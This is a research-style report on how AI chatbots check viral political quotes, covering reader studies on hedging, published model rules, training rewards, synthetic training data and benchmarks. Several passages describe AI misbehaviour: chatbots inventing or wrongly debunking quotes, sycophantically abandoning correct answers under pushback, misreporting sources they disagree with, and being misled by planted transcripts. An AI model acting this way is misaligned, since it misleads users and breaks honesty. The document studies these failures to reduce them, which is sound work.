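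Trust in a true headline fell by about one point when a chatbot wrongly called it false, while trust in a false headline rose by less than half a point when a chatbot wrongly called it true. People trusted the true headlines more to begin with, so trust in them had more room to fall. The headlines the chatbots got wrong may also have been unusual, because the chatbots generated the verdicts themselves. If the pattern holds for quotes, wrongly calling a real quote fake would lower trust in it more than wrongly calling a fake quote real would raise trust in it.

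Renault and colleagues tested AI fact checks in a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 US participants. The fact checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks do in other studies. For comparison, Glauser describes a study of more than 14,000 people in which professional warning labels cut belief in false headlines by nearly 28%.

Democrats and Republicans responded differently to a fact check when researchers told them it came from Grok, but not when they were told it came from Perplexity. In another study, He and colleagues built one chatbot to lean left and another to lean right, and found that a chatbot's politics mattered much less. How far participants thought the chatbot was from their own politics made a difference only for true headlines that favoured the other side. These participants saw only a list of outlets each chatbot would use,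 such as The Guardian or Fox News, whereas many people already have an opinion of Grok. That may explain the different results, though neither study tested it. A reader who distrusts Grok can still watch a recording, so a reply about a quote should depend as little as possible on the assistant's reputation.

### How readers take words of doubt

Small changes in wording can have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people saw how an AI's answer began and decided whether to rely on it. Only 4% relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". Every rate is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so minor differences between phrases mean little. But readers clearly treated "I'm not sure" as a reason to disregard the answer rather than trust it slightly less.

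Whether an AI expresses doubt in the first person may also matter. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began "I'm not sure, but...", people were less likely to agree with it and more likely to answer correctly. Further analysis suggested that they did better because they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The difference between the two phrasings may itself be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't prove that the first-person version works better. For a quote, "I couldn't find a recording" is still preferable to "It is unclear whether she said this", because readers learn whose search failed.

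Hedging doesn't help when an answer is correct. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, showed 304 people AI answers in a hedged, neutral or emphatic tone. The answers in the fact-checking task were always correct, so hedging them could only do harm. Across this task and one about opinions, hedged answers moved people 10.6 points towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.6 for neutral answers and 13.2 for emphatic ones. People moved away from the AI's position in 23% of cases after a hedged answer and in about 18% after a neutral or emphatic one. Emphatic wording was therefore no more persuasive than neutral wording. When an assistant has the full transcript, it should just say whether the words are in it.

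Participants misread the AI's position about one time in ten. When they did, they moved against its actual position 75% of the time, compared with 13% for everyone else. Replies about quotes could easily cause the same confusion, because a bare "No" means the quote is fake if the user asked "Did he say this?" and real if the user asked "Is this fake?" "He didn't say this" is safer, even if it repeats the question.

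Hedging every answer is a poor policy for an assistant that is usually right. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and adding a standard caution to each makes readers 20 percentage points less likely to accept it. Readers would then accept two fewer wrong answers and 18 fewer right ones. If only half the answers were right, they would accept ten fewer of each.

Hedging works best when the assistant can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers who knew the right answers added hedges only to an AI's mistakes. People's acceptance of those mistakes fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct answers barely changed. When the AI's own measure of uncertainty determined where to hedge, 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct answers. Acceptance then fell by similar amounts for right and wrong answers,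 and neither drop was statistically significant. The test was small, but it shows why better wording can't make up for a model that can't reliably detect its own mistakes.

Models sometimes have useful information about their own reliability that readers never see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability a model assigned to its answer with readers' estimates of the chance that it was right. The 301 participants, who saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

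The researchers then produced versions of each explanation that opened with low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers estimated the model's accuracy better and could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones. An assistant checking a quote could apply this by saying "almost certainly" only when the evidence is strong. It should also keep an "I can't tell" reply short, because three paragraphs about a senator's career would make the answer look better researched without adding evidence about the quote.

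Marking individual doubtful words seems less promising. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking single words made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find its mistakes. Readers may have assumed that every unmarked word was reliable. Showing uncertainty for the answer as a whole made people less confident in their own final answers.

### Whether "I could not confirm this" means "false"

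Readers often take a lack of evidence as a sign that a claim is false. Park, Park and colleagues tested this in *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking* (2021) with 11,145 Americans aged 18 to 36 and ten rumours that Snopes had rated unproven. Each person rated a rumour, saw one of five fact-check labels or none, and rated it again on a scale from −2 (definitely false) to 2 (definitely true). People who saw "Lack of Evidence" gave final ratings 0.21 points lower than those who saw no label, close to the result for "Mostly False". "Mixed Evidence" and "Divided Evidence" made no significant difference.

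"Unverifiable" usually had a similar effect in the experiments by He and colleagues. It lowered trust in false headlines in both studies, but its effect on true headlines changed direction between them. Not all of these effects were statistically significant. DeVerna and colleagues, by contrast, found that belief in false headlines rose when ChatGPT was unsure. Its unsure answers often began "It is possible that..." before saying that it had no information. Some readers may have remembered the possibility and skipped the rest, but the experiment didn't test this.

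"I could not confirm this" therefore has no fixed meaning for readers. They probably lean towards reading it as "false", though an opening that stresses that the quote is possible may push them towards "true". None of these experiments tested that exact sentence on a quote.

Whether the lean towards "false" is a mistake depends on how likely the search was to find a real quote. A failed search counts heavily against a quote from a televised speech but very little against one from a private event. A reader told only "I could not confirm this" can't tell which case applies. If that answer makes all readers slightly more doubtful, they will trust the supposed speech quote too much and may doubt the private remark too much.

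Mistaken disbelief may also be hard to undo. Park and colleagues found that people who initially doubted a rumour moved 0.59 points when it was labelled mostly true, while those who initially believed one moved 0.82 points when it was labelled mostly false. Participants had formed these first impressions themselves, so the result is only indirect evidence about readers whom an assistant has wrongly made suspicious of a real quote.

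### Where to put the doubt and the evidence

There is little evidence on where in an answer a caveat works best. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) tested disclaimers on short passages of medical, financial and AI-generated information. Bold disclaimers at the end had the most influence on average, but the differences between positions were not statistically significant. Disclaimers did little when the passage looked credible. Influence was self-reported, and people don't always know what influenced them.

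Steyvers and colleagues put the doubt at the start of every explanation they altered, so their results don't show whether the start is better than the end. For now, the main reasons to put the doubt first are the risk that a screenshot will crop it out if it comes later and the expert opinion in NPR's report.

Readers seem to value the evidence more than any description of the AI's confidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking sites, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open on the same page. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. They used the documents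 less when they had an explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed weak.

The documents were one click away, which probably helped. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people opened at least one source link only 22–28% of the time, so a link alone may leave most readers relying on the assistant's word. Evidence about a quote is often only a few lines long, so the reply can include the relevant passage from the transcript and link to the rest. It should also name the source, because participants tried to work out how reliable the documents were even though Warren and colleagues had deliberately hidden where they came from.

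Together, the experiments favour replies that state the finding plainly and tell the reader how much weight to give it. The replies suggested earlier for the televised speech and the private dinner mostly do this. The first would be better if it also quoted what the senator did say on the subject. The second ends by saying that there may be no record to find, which should help stop the reader from taking an inconclusive search as proof that the quote is fake.

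This is an inference from experiments on other material, so researchers should test such replies on readers. They could show people the same quote with either "I could not confirm this" or one of these fuller replies, then compare people's beliefs with what the evidence justifies. If each person judged one quote and about half believed it, an experiment with 400 readers per wording would have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference.

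## Training a model to verify quotes

Before training a model to check quotes, a developer has to decide what a good answer looks like. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how their models should behave, and both use these documents in training. Neither document has a rule specifically about viral quotes, but several general rules apply.

### What the published rules ask for

In its Model Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) ranks the outcomes for an unsure model from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A model that lacks confidence should search, hedge or explain why it can't answer confidently. It should also leave out any uncertain detail that the answer doesn't need. Following that rule would have kept the invented "moral compass" quote out of Grok's reply about Zohran Mamdani.

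The ranking places a confident wrong answer below no answer but doesn't specify how much worse it is. If it is only slightly worse, a model should call quotes fake on fairly weak evidence. If it is ten times worse, the model should hardly ever do so. A developer has to choose a number for this difference, such as the penalty Kalai and colleagues propose, before the ranking can guide training.

OpenAI tells its models never to avoid a political topic "solely because it is sensitive or controversial." It also wants the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question, so "Did she say this?" and "Why did she say this?" should lead to the same finding about whether she said it.

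One of OpenAI's examples is a poor guide to the second question. A user asks why Acme Company wants to acquire XYZ Corporation, which assumes that it does. The approved answer opens with "There are reports suggesting", goes through possible reasons, and mentions only at the end that neither company has confirmed anything. An answer about a viral quote that followed this order would put the doubt at the end, where a screenshot is most likely to crop it out. OpenAI may have fixed this. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes don't include the text of the new rules.

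Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, relies more on judgement than on rules. It says Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, even when official bodies take a different position. It treats answers kept vague to avoid controversy as a form of dishonesty, called "epistemic cowardice". It also rules out creating false impressions through "technically true statements" or selective emphasis. This comes close to a rule on clipped quotes, because a bare "Yes, Senator Britt said that" would be technically true but misleading.

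Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to be rightly seen as fair by people across the political spectrum. The word "rightly" matters if most of the popular fakes in a given month target one party. An assistant that softened a few verdicts to even out the count between parties might look fairer, but it would no longer deserve a reputation for fairness.

Anthropic gives its models further instructions at the start of each conversation. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, tells the model not to confirm or deny claims about events after June 2026 that it can't verify without a search. A similar rule would have stopped Grok from writing that Mark Carney had never been prime minister. Another instruction could cause trouble because it lets Claude decline to give a yes-or-no answer about "complex or contested issues or figures". A senator may be a contested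 figure, but the question of whether she said a particular sentence usually has a yes-or-no answer, and the model should give it.

xAI has published the instructions that Grok receives on X. The version of May 2025 told it to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". That could help with a second-hand quote, but it doesn't tell the model what evidence should satisfy it, and the only searchable transcript of a speech often comes from a news organisation. Instructions of this kind are also easy to change. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that xAI's risk framework of August 2025 described no measures against unauthorised edits, although such an edit had led Grok to make frequent antisemitic comments a month earlier.

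Neither these companies nor Google appears to have published a standard for how thoroughly a model must search before calling a quote fake, or for when it can accept a news report in place of a recording. Anyone training a model to check quotes has to write those rules.

Publishing a rule also doesn't ensure that models follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models on 2,360 prompts drawn from the specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average. It did worse on avoiding political manipulation, while OpenAI's models tended to do better on presenting varied political opinions, but both skills are different from checking a quote.

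### Tying an answer to exact source text

Developers can stop a model from misquoting a source by making it copy the source's exact words. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called GopherCite to back up each answer with a passage from a web page. The system ran a Google search and gave the model text from the results. The model wrote an answer, then the title of a page, then the passage. While the model wrote the passage, the software allowed only words that continued some stretch of the retrieved text, so the model could not change the wording.

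To train GopherCite, researchers had people compare pairs of answers and choose the better-supported one. The researchers then trained a second model to predict those choices and used its scores as the reward. GopherCite could also use the scores to withhold answers that rated too low.

Human raters judged 80% of GopherCite's answers to be good on a set of ordinary factual questions and 67% on a set of harder ones that needed explanations. When GopherCite skipped the third of questions it was least sure of, those figures rose to 90% and 80%. On 100 ordinary questions, abstaining would have cut the number of bad answers from 20 to about 7, but it would also have withheld about 20 good ones. That is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least one and a half times as much harm as a good one does good. Abstaining worked better on the harder questions, where it would have avoided about 20 bad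 answers per 100 and withheld about 14 good ones.

GopherCite is far behind current models, but its age doesn't explain why it could support a false answer with a real quote. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and cited a real passage about the company's slogan that matched the answer.

Later systems use software rather than the model to copy quotes. Anthropic's Citations feature, released in January 2025, splits a document into sentences and has the model point to the ones it used. The software then copies those sentences from the document. The cited text is therefore exact, though the model can still misdescribe it in the rest of its answer.

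An assistant can use the same idea to check a quote from a user. The software ignores capitalization and punctuation, then searches the transcript for the exact sequence of words. ChatGPT's version of Justin Trudeau's remark, "stupid trade war", would not match a transcript of his press conference. The software could then find the closest passage and show the user which words differ. It should allow for harmless differences, because Hansard's reporters tidy up speech and a translated quote will never match the original.

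String matching can reliably check only whether the words appear on the page. Senator Britt's clip, the BBC's spliced fragments, the reporter's question on Factbase and the fake Vance post would all pass this test. To catch these, the model also has to do the harder work of reading the surrounding passage, checking who was speaking, and determining whether the page is a record of the event or a report about a claim.

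### Rewarding a search

Copying helps only after the model has found the right page. Developers can train it to search by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a well-known example, the model reasons, writes a search query, reads the results, and repeats this until it answers. It earns a reward if its final answer matches the correct one. Models trained this way weren't shown how to search, and they did better on factual questions than the same models with an ordinary search step added.

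When there are only two likely verdicts, rewarding only the final verdict also rewards lucky guesses. If half the quotes are fake, a model that skips the search and always answers "fake" will be right about half the time, and each correct guess will earn the same reward as a correct verdict based on careful checking.

The share of real quotes in the training data affects how much a model gains by searching. Suppose a developer takes the quotes from fact-checkers' archives, where only about 8% of verdicts are "true". A model that always answers "fake" would score 0.92 points per quote without searching. A model that searches, finds records for 95% of the real quotes and calls everything else fake would score 0.996, a gain of less than 0.08. If half the quotes were real, always answering "fake" would score 0.5 and searching would score 0.975, a gain about six times as large.

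Balancing the data doesn't help with quotes that a search can rarely settle. In the earlier example, "fake" is still right 56% of the time when a search for a remark from a private event finds nothing, so this reward encourages the model to guess. Xuan and colleagues found that training a model to search can also make it more confident in its wrong answers.

A developer could reward the model for its evidence as well as its verdict. The model would earn the full reward for "real" only if it also cited a passage from the primary record, and for "she didn't say this at the rally" only if it cited a complete transcript of the rally. Software could compare the citation with the log of pages the model had opened, so that the model couldn't add a plausible source it hadn't opened. No published study appears to have tested this reward on politicians' quotes. A model rewarded for citing sources may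 also cite ones it doesn't need, like the mumps article in Perplexity's answer about the Gulf of Mexico.

Training could also teach the model to trust web pages too much. If every matching page in training is genuine, the model gets no practice at detecting planted ones. OpenAI tells its models to ignore, by default, any instructions in web pages, but a planted transcript can mislead a model without containing any if it looks like a real record. Developers can add forged transcripts to the training searches so that the model learns to compare a page with an official copy or a recording.

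Too many forgeries in training would cause the opposite error. If half the matching pages in training were forged but only 2% were forged in real use, the model would learn that a matching page is as likely to be forged as authentic, and it would doubt many authentic quotes. Some models already make a similar mistake by calling genuine news fake. The developer could keep forgeries rare in most of the training and use a separate set of harder cases to teach the model how to recognise them.

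### Rewarding honest doubt

The simplest way to make abstention worthwhile is to give it a score between those for right and wrong answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

The method samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model gives four answers about a quote: one right, two wrong and one "I can't tell". If only right answers earn a point, the average is 0.25, and training discourages "I can't tell" as much as the wrong answers. With the three-way reward (1 for right, 0 for "I can't tell" and −1 for wrong), the average is −0.25, so training makes "I can't tell" more likely and still discourages the wrong answers, which score well below average.

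The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models and tested them on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieval. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the three-way reward reduced wrong answers by 28.9% and improved a truthfulness score by 21.1%. That score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so abstaining doesn't directly change it.

A one-point penalty for wrongly calling a quote fake is too small. After a failed search for the private remark, answering "fake" would still earn about 0.11 points on average, so the model would learn to give that answer. The nine-point penalty that goes with a 90% threshold would prevent this.

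Starting with such a large penalty could make the model evasive, though. If an untrained model is right 60% of the time, it loses an average of three points per answer. The quickest way to raise its score is to stop answering, but then it gets no practice at finding records. A developer could start with a small penalty for wrong answers and raise it as the model improves. The developer could also give a small penalty for abstaining when the search tool could have reached the record, and none when it couldn't. The developer knows whether the record was reachable during training, though not afterwards. These are proposals, and a developer would have to check that the trained model still answers when the transcript is easy to find.

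*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani, Puri and colleagues, takes a different approach. The model always answers, but it also states its confidence as a number, q. The reward is

correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong verdict stated with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and the same verdict stated with 55% confidence earns about −0.30. The table shows both confidence levels for a model that is right 90% of the time and for one that is right 55% of the time.

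| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average if right 90% of the time | Average if right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 0.55 | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

The squared term comes from the Brier score, so the model again does best by stating its real chance of being right. If that chance is p, the best average reward is p², which increases with p, so the model also has a reason to choose the likelier verdict. Without the formula's first term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

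Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several articles. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model got 63% right, but its stated confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average. With the new reward, it got 62% right and its confidence was off by only 3 points. On math problems, the new reward reduced the error in confidence from 26 points to 10. It also improved calibration on kinds of questions the model wasn't trained on, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse.

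This is strong evidence that a model can learn to report its confidence with almost no loss of accuracy. Using the method for quotes raises two further problems. First, the model's confidence will depend on the share of real quotes in its training data. If half are real, it will learn that a televised remark has a 5% chance of being genuine when a search fails to find it. Among users who ask mostly about real quotes, the right figure could be 31%. A developer could vary the share during training and give the model clues to it, such as who posted the quote.

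Second, users need confidence expressed in words, and OpenAI discourages percentages by default, so the assistant would have to turn 0.95 into "almost certainly" and 0.56 into "I can't tell". The reward depends only on the number, so a model could report 0.56 correctly and still write an answer that sounds sure. A second model could grade how certain the answer sounds, but people often disagree about that too.

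### Making training examples from transcripts

To compute any of these rewards, the developer must already know the correct answer for each quote. Fact-checkers' archives contain too few real quotes, and hiring people to research thousands of new ones would be slow. Official transcripts are a cheaper source, because a developer can take a real statement from one and change it in a known way.

To illustrate how the examples would work, suppose a finance minister told parliament, "We will cut the fuel tax in March, but only if the budget passes."

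| Change | What the user asks about | What the assistant should answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | The full sentence | She said it |
| Altered | "We will abolish the fuel tax in March, but only if the budget passes." | She said "cut", not "abolish" |
| Clipped | "We will cut the fuel tax in March." | She said these words, but made the cut depend on the budget |
| Reassigned | The full sentence, credited to the opposition leader | The finance minister said it |
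| Transcript withheld | Any of the above | I couldn't find a record of the debate, so I can't tell |

The last row matters most for training the model to abstain. The developer can give the model the same quote twice, once when its search tool can find the transcript and once when it can't, so that the model can tell the two cases apart only by what it finds. Reassigned quotes should include an interviewer's words credited to the official, which is how George Stephanopoulos's words about Iranian power plants could end up attributed to Rubio.

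Making altered and reassigned quotes is mostly mechanical, but making clipped ones takes judgement because many cuts don't change the meaning. People would have to mark which ones do. The developer should include plenty of harmless cuts, for which the right answer is a plain yes, because a model trained to object to every cut would warn users about nearly every quotation in a newspaper.

The training answers should also make claims only about that debate, since the minister may have promised to "abolish" the tax somewhere else. Transcripts contain mistakes. For example, Factbase's page about Iran attributes a reporter's question to Trump, so training on it would teach a model to confirm the quote as his. Checking a random sample of transcripts against recordings would show how common such errors are.

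A model can also learn to spot the changes without checking anything. There is good evidence of this from FEVER, a similar dataset published in 2018. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims, many by altering sentences taken from Wikipedia, and models had to decide whether Wikipedia supported them. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that a model given only the claims did almost as well as systems that read the evidence. Phrases such as "did not" were more common in false claims, and the model had learned to rely on them.

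Altered quotes could have similar giveaways. If a language model writes all the changes, it may favour certain words or make the statements more dramatic. The developer can test for this by asking a model to sort real quotes from altered ones without access to transcripts. If the model does much better than chance, the developer should rewrite the altered quotes. The developer can also process real and altered quotes the same way, for example by turning both into screenshots with the same software.

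The real quotes in the training data should include strange ones. If every strange quote is invented, the model will learn to reject real remarks like Ted Cruz's slip about pedophiles. Parliamentary records contain many slips, jokes and insults that a developer could collect. The questions should vary too, since users also ask "Is this fake?", "Why did she say this?" and "What does this mean for the budget?"

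FEVER shows that people can produce large numbers of claims by altering real sentences. No published study appears to have trained a chat assistant on politicians' statements altered in these ways, so it is unknown how well the skill would carry over to real viral posts.

### Real words that the model rejects

Some real quotes are false or offensive, and a model may have learned not to repeat such things. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whether this makes models misreport what a source says. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each describing the conclusion of a large study. The documents in each pair differed only in their main claim, which agreed with what models believe in one and conflicted with it in the other. The models had to summarise each document, so a faithful summary would report the claim either way, with a separate disclaimer if necessary.

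Every model was less faithful when it disagreed with the source, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and reported the conflicting claim faithfully in 66.7% of cases. When the researchers asked it to reason first, that fell to 10.3%, often because it presented the document as a parody or a thought experiment. The share of faithful summaries also fell for claims it agreed with, to 42.4%.

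The same behaviour could lead a model to debunk real quotes. Suppose a health official tells a committee that a vaccine causes a disease it doesn't cause. A good answer would confirm that he said this and explain that the claim is false. A model reluctant to repeat the claim might soften his words or decide that the transcript must be satire.

Zahraei and colleagues traced much of the problem to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a stage of training in which developers show the model pairs of answers and train it to favour the one that people or another model preferred. For the largest Tulu 3 model, the gap grew from 4.2 points before DPO to 31.2 points after it. On safety-related documents, the share of summaries that reversed the claim without telling the reader rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. The researchers suspect that graders marked down even accurate summaries for repeating harmful claims.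 With the safety examples removed from the training, DPO still added 11.5 points to the gap.

Quotes may be easier to handle than these documents. "The senator said vaccines cause this disease" reports a claim without endorsing it, while a summary of a study sounds more like an endorsement. Models also stayed mostly faithful to political and ideological documents when they answered directly, probably because they had no firm belief about the claims. The risk is therefore greater for officials' false statements about science, health or social groups.

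Instructing the model to be faithful did not solve the problem, so a developer would probably have to change the training data. The preference pairs could include genuine quotes that contain false claims, with the preferred answer confirming the quote and then correcting the claim. The rejected answers would either deny that the official said it or confirm the quote without mentioning that the claim is false. This remedy follows from the suspected cause, but the researchers did not test it on quotes.

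### Standing by an answer

A user who dislikes a correct answer may object to it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had a user tell several models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. That model is long out of date, but Gemini's series of wrong names for Jon Wiener's quote shows that the behaviour persisted into 2026.

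Training on human preferences can encourage models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that people, and the models trained to predict their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable, and said that an added reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed.

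Synthetic data can reduce the problem. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user gave an opinion about a claim, then asked whether the claim was true. They chose the opinions at random, so agreeing with the user didn't help the model find the answer. Models trained on these prompts followed users' opinions less often. The researchers left out claims that the model couldn't judge correctly on its own, since training on those might have taught it to answer at random. This suggests training a model only on quotes for which it can find the record.

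If every objection in training is wrong, the model may learn never to change its answer. If its first answers about quotes were right 90% of the time, it could keep that accuracy by ignoring every objection, so training would do little to teach it to check again. Grok behaved like this when it defended its claim about Carney. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, found that training a model only to resist persuasion made it keep its answers too often, while training it only to accept persuasion made it too easy to mislead. Training on both kinds of example worked better.

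A developer could write four kinds of training conversations for quote checks. In the first, the assistant is right and the user objects without evidence, so the assistant should repeat its finding and show the passage. In the second, the assistant is right and the user offers bad evidence, such as a link to a parody account, so the assistant should open the link and explain why its answer hasn't changed. In the third, the assistant is wrong and the user supplies the real transcript, so the assistant should correct itself. In the fourth, the assistant is wrong but the user offers only a hunch, as Wiener did about the St. Paul rally, so the assistant should search again and report the result, even if it finds nothing.

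The reward should depend on whether the final answer matches the record, not on whether the assistant changed its mind. The developer should also make the first answer wrong in about half of the training conversations, far more often than in real use, so that an assistant that always ignores objections is rewarded only about half the time.

Some users will keep objecting after they have seen the passage. In an example from OpenAI, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the approved reply restates the scientific consensus and adds that the assistant isn't there to persuade anyone. The assistant can handle a disputed quote the same way. It can write, "She says 'cut' at 14 minutes and 20 seconds in the recording. You can listen to it here," without arguing further.

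## Building a test for quote verification

Training on altered transcripts might teach a model to check quotes, or only to do well on altered transcripts. To find out, a developer has to test the model on the kinds of quotes people ask about. AVeriTeC, a public set of fact-checked claims, offers a way to grade evidence as well as verdicts, and Full Fact's benchmark shows how to follow the same questions from day to day, but neither concentrates on quotes.

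### What existing benchmarks cover

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims from fact checks by 50 organisations. Paid annotators turned each fact check into a series of questions and answered them from web pages. Another annotator, who saw only those questions and answers, chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The last verdict includes claims that are technically true but leave out important context, so it suits clipped quotes.

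Quotes make up 7.7% of the 1,000 claims in the test portion. If about a quarter of them are genuine, as with the test claims overall, there are only about 20 genuine quotes, too few to measure false debunks. Some quotes in the dataset also have nothing to do with officials, such as a line in the training portion about being nice to nerds that a gossip page credited to Bill Gates.

Most of AVeriTeC's 500 development claims are false, so verdict accuracy alone is a poor measure. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o got 53.2% of the verdicts right without evidence. Answering "refuted" every time would have scored 61%. HerO, which reads retrieved pages, scored 75.2%, only 14 points above that baseline.

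AVeriTeC's official score gives credit for a verdict only if the system's evidence is close enough to the annotators' evidence. This helps because a model can reach the right verdict with invented evidence. When asked about the vitamins in dandelion greens, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict but supported it with a statement it had made up and attributed to the US Department of Agriculture. In a quote test, inventing a statement would be a serious error even if the verdict were right.

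Comparing evidence automatically is difficult, though. The original software compared wording, and a set of evidence needed a score of 0.25 to pass. When two groups of people annotated the same 100 claims, their evidence scored an average of only 0.22 against each other. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers switched to a language model that compares individual facts for the 2025 competition. The best system that year scored 33%. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a winning score of 63% for the previous year. The drop was due to the new scoring and to new rules that limited model size and allowed only a minute per claim, not to worse systems. Evidence for a quote should be easier to compare, because it is usually one passage in one record.

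AVeriTeC also leaves out much of what people ask about. It is entirely in English and excludes claims that depend on images or video, so it can't test how an assistant handles a screenshot or a clip. Its newest claims date from December 2021, and current models have probably seen many of the fact checks in training.

Full Fact's benchmark is newer and already running. For the first report, staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, then graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Full Fact scored factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation. No chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions, but some presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact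 plans more reports over the next year.

The topics the report mentions, such as voter ID and asylum support, concern rules and figures rather than who said what. Asking every day would work well for quotes too, but the test would need a different definition of consistency. The right answer about a new quote can change within days, while the right answer about voter ID stays the same until the rules change. A quote test should therefore penalise a changed answer only when the evidence hasn't changed.

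### Choosing the quotes

The test needs genuine, altered, fabricated, misattributed and clipped quotes, and quotes with no accessible record. Genuine quotes should make up a large share because only they can show when a model wrongly calls a real quote fake, an error that NewsGuard's audit does not catch. They should also sound as surprising as the fakes. The public data from Wack and Warren's study of Grok is a good source because it includes posts that people actually doubted.

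The test can include two versions of each clipped quote, one clipped and one in its full passage. An assistant should confirm both but add the missing context to the clipped one. If it warns about both, it has learned to flag short quotes instead of checking the surrounding text.

Fabricated quotes are harder to obtain safely. Fakes that are already circulating are realistic, but fact-checkers may have debunked them. Researchers can invent new quotes that no page discusses, but a convincing fake attributed to a real senator could leak and go viral. Researchers should never post these quotes, and they should remove the officials' names before publishing the test.

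Old quotes show whether an assistant can search archives. For new quotes, researchers should ask the assistant on the day a quote starts to spread, then again a day later and a week later. Each time, human checkers should write down what the available evidence supports before they see the assistant's replies. NPR did something similar when it graded chatbots' answers against fact-check documents from NewsGuard.

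The test should cover several languages. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes a study of 151,872 answers about the US midterms that found significant gaps between replies in English and Spanish. The test should include English quotes in Spanish questions and Spanish quotes in English questions. The assistant should give the original words beside a translation, and a grader who knows both languages should decide whether a difference in wording is an alteration or just a translator's choice.

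Researchers should ask about each quote in a neutral form ("Did the senator say this?"), a form that assumes it is real ("Why did the senator say this?"), and a form that suggests it is fake ("This is fake, isn't it?"). They should ask each question in a new conversation with the assistant's memory turned off, so that one answer can't influence the next. They should also score each form separately, because Suzgun and colleagues found that false premises made chatbots much less accurate.

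### Comparing parties

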